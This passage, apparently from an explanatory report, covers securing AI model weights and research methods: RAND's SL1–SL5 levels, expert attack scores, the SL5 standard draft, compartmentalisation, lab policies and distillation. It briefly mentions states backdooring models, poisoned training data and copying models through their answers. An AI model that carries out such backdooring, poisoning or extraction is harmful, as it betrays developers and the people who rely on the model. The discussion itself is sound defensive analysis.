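| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with more than one factor, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
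| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee's access | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
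| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone near the weights, eight independent layers |

Independent layers should keep one failure from exposing the weights. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers failed independently, the chance of getting through them all would be 9% at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and less than 0.01% at SL5. Real layers are seldom that independent. For example, a bribed administrator who manages four of SL5's eight layers could defeat all four at once.

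### Reading the estimates

Experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). One vector is finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. Suppose it scored 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 for the five classes. These scores are hypothetical, but the rules for interpreting them are RAND's.

A score of 1 means the attack is probably beyond that class. RAND puts the defence against a vector in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1, so defences against zero-days would start at SL3. The score of 3 describes the most capable attacker in a very mixed class. It would fit a crime syndicate, but a disgruntled employee with no hacking skills might score 1.

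An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and the experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. The 5 for the strongest states therefore doesn't mean that they would get the weights. Each score describes a single operation. If each operation had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent operations would have an 88% chance of at least one success. RAND thinks the top states can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 type a year.

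Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight vectors.

These scores are opinions rather than measurements. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of their views. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, human spies and the capabilities of states, where public evidence is scarce and a developer most needs expert help.

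If the scores are wrong, RAND expects them to be too low, because many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. It also warns against judging a system's security by the price of breaking in. A new flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for almost nothing.

### The SL5 standard

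In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company would have to build to reach SL5. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI laboratories. The task force's web edition of the standard (2026), updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls in 10 families.

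The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. NIST leaves blanks in many of its controls for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills them in for SL5. For example, NIST tells an organisation to limit who may enter a facility without an escort and offers several ways to define that group. The overlay limits this group to people with the highest of its five grades of staff vetting, and requires two of them to be present at all times. An organisation that already follows SP 800-53 can see what it would have to add.

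The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most valuable models and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there. Experiments written by AI models run on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

Each enclave is confined to one building and has a physical limit on its outgoing traffic. Staff have to carry anything that exceeds this limit, such as a checkpoint, on encrypted drives. The rooms have no windows unless safety rules require them, no wireless devices, and shielding against radio signals that could reveal what a computer is doing.

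This first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to prepare. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't easily shield a data centre after building it or add a security feature to a chip that is already on sale. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators, the chips that run models, to protect their own memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this, and researchers have forged that processor's reports. Chip makers need to know about such requirements while they design a chip.

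The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft links this urgency to AI that can do AI research, noting that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Such a model would be a tempting target, and its owner might earn more by using it internally than by selling access to it.

The design suits internal use because a network with no outside connection can't serve customers over the internet. The draft therefore does little to protect a model sold to the public. RAND's version of SL5 has the same gap. It exempts weights in production use from complete isolation and calls for research into tamper-resistant devices that could run a model without releasing its weights.

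Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect malicious training data made by a skilled attacker, although the draft requires companies to screen for it. If long-distance links can't be secured against states, training one model across several sites may become impractical. The draft suggests, as a speculative workaround, carrying each day's training updates between sites on physical drives.

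Existing standards also have a gap below SL5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats AI data centres as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place. A July workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a US government framework for AI data centres. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a NIST draft that draws on experience with supercomputers.

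### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A competitor that can't steal a model might steal the methods for building one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study published in July, applies the five-level scale to these methods. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who could capture all of two years' progress would cut the cost of a training run by a factor of eight, from $100 million to $12.5 million.

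A thief who steals model weights has one working model immediately, whereas stolen methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

Methods are much harder to confine than weights. A training method might be only a few lines of code, and it might also be described in a design document, a slide and a chat message, and remembered by everyone who worked on it. Limits on outgoing network traffic can't stop somebody describing it over the phone. Outsiders can sometimes work out a method from a product's behaviour, without any leak.

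Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how complicated it is, so size may not protect the most valuable ideas. Their experts pointed out that a breakthrough such as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

The study lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to reveal information in conversation, and former employees taking knowledge with them. Experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend on the defender's mistakes.

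The main defence is to divide the knowledge into compartments:

- At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At the third, the company formally defines compartments, labels documents and monitors what passes between them.
- At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so an administrator of one can't read another.
- At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, all sensitive work happens at approved sites, and some staff might have to live there.

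SL5 would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods.

This study rests on thinner evidence than the 2024 report. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person at a workshop in May 2025. According to the study, the experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. A middling score may therefore mean that the experts disagreed, not that the attack would work about half the time.

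The experts' backgrounds also affected their answers. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the cost, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts have probably seen more attacks of this kind, but they may also be used to workplaces that accept slower research in exchange for security.

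### What the laboratories say they do

AI companies have promised in published policies to provide stronger security for more dangerous models. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies didn't yet contain concrete plans for security measures. The 2025 versions were more specific.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the third of its own safety levels, and published a report on the protections. The report described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing traffic. Anthropic intended the standard to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. Days earlier, it had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The standard's stated aim was therefore lower than that of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

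Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the company planned only SL2 in its 2025 policy for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. That would leave such models exposed to crime syndicates. Nevo doesn't mention that the same policy recommended SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

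Nevo also says that OpenAI didn't commit to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI's April 2025 policy listed types of control, such as access management and independent audits, though it didn't tie them to a level on RAND's scale.

A company can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time, so a promise from 2025 is weak evidence of what it will do with a later model. Most of what outsiders know about the actual protections comes from the companies. Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral tested the protection around the weights. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team to attack the system with access to its design and code. Even a published summary of such tests would give outsiders better evidence than a list of controls.

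### Whether anyone can keep out the strongest states

Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, wants the US government to lead a national effort to make SL5 possible. Nevo argues that companies will underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. A company that spent heavily on security while its rivals didn't could also fall behind.

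The plan starts with a feasibility study and small prototype sites that run models but don't train them. The government would then own full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every three months, US intelligence and military hackers would attack important AI systems to test them. Nevo says that developing these tools wouldn't in itself slow AI down, because the government and companies could decide later whether to use them.

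Experts whom RAND interviewed raised two opposite objections to SL5. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Either view, if correct, would make SL5 a waste of money. Severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, which had far more experience of foreign spies than an AI company has, lend some support to the second view. RAND defines SL5 only as protection that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

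Even if SL5 can't keep out the strongest states every time, it could force them to use one of their few top-priority operations on a theft that currently takes less effort. It would also protect against all weaker attackers. These are good reasons to build some of the defences, but they don't show that the most expensive ones are worth their cost.

It is harder to estimate how much security slows research. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival, and security slows its research by 10%. It loses a tenth of a month of its lead every month, so the lead lasts five years. If security halves its speed, the lead lasts only one year. But a rival that stole the weights could catch up with the current model as soon as it got the copy running. The right amount of security therefore depends on both the slowdown and the chance of theft, and nobody has measured either.

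RAND's experts also argued about which measures cause the slowdown. Some wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as sharply about limiting outgoing traffic. The narrow interfaces described earlier would ease the dispute over how many people should have access.

Nevo's case is strongest for the prototypes and for better chip security. Both take a long time, and both would help against weaker attackers even if SL5 proved unattainable. The case for the full-scale sites is weaker until a prototype shows that researchers can work at such a site at a reasonable speed. A prototype that only runs models won't show whether this is true for training.

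### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The attacker signs up as a customer, sends the model many questions and saves the answers. The attacker then trains another model, called the student, to give similar answers to the same questions. The student's weights will be different, but it may acquire much of the skill needed to answer those questions. Developers use the same technique legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

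RAND's 38 attack vectors include distillation. They also include model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Encryption, signatures and secure hardware don't prevent distillation even when they work perfectly, because it uses answers the company sends out on purpose.

Collecting the answers can be cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, a million 1,000-token answers would cost a customer under $5,000, plus the provider's profit margin. At about four bytes per token, they would total four gigabytes, or 0.4% of the estimated terabyte of text that OpenAI sends out each day.

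At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many answers a single credential can obtain. If the limit were 10,000, an attacker with 100 accounts could still collect a million answers. To prevent this, the company would have to notice that the same attacker controlled the accounts. It could also withhold details that help a student model learn, such as the probabilities the original model assigned to alternative words, but the answers have to remain useful to paying customers.

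To distill a model, an attacker needs another capable model to start from and enough computing power to train it, and the result may do poorly on tasks that the attacker's questions didn't cover. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. A developer can rule out distillation by outside customers only by not offering them the model, which has little downside for an internal research model but defeats the purpose of a commercial one.
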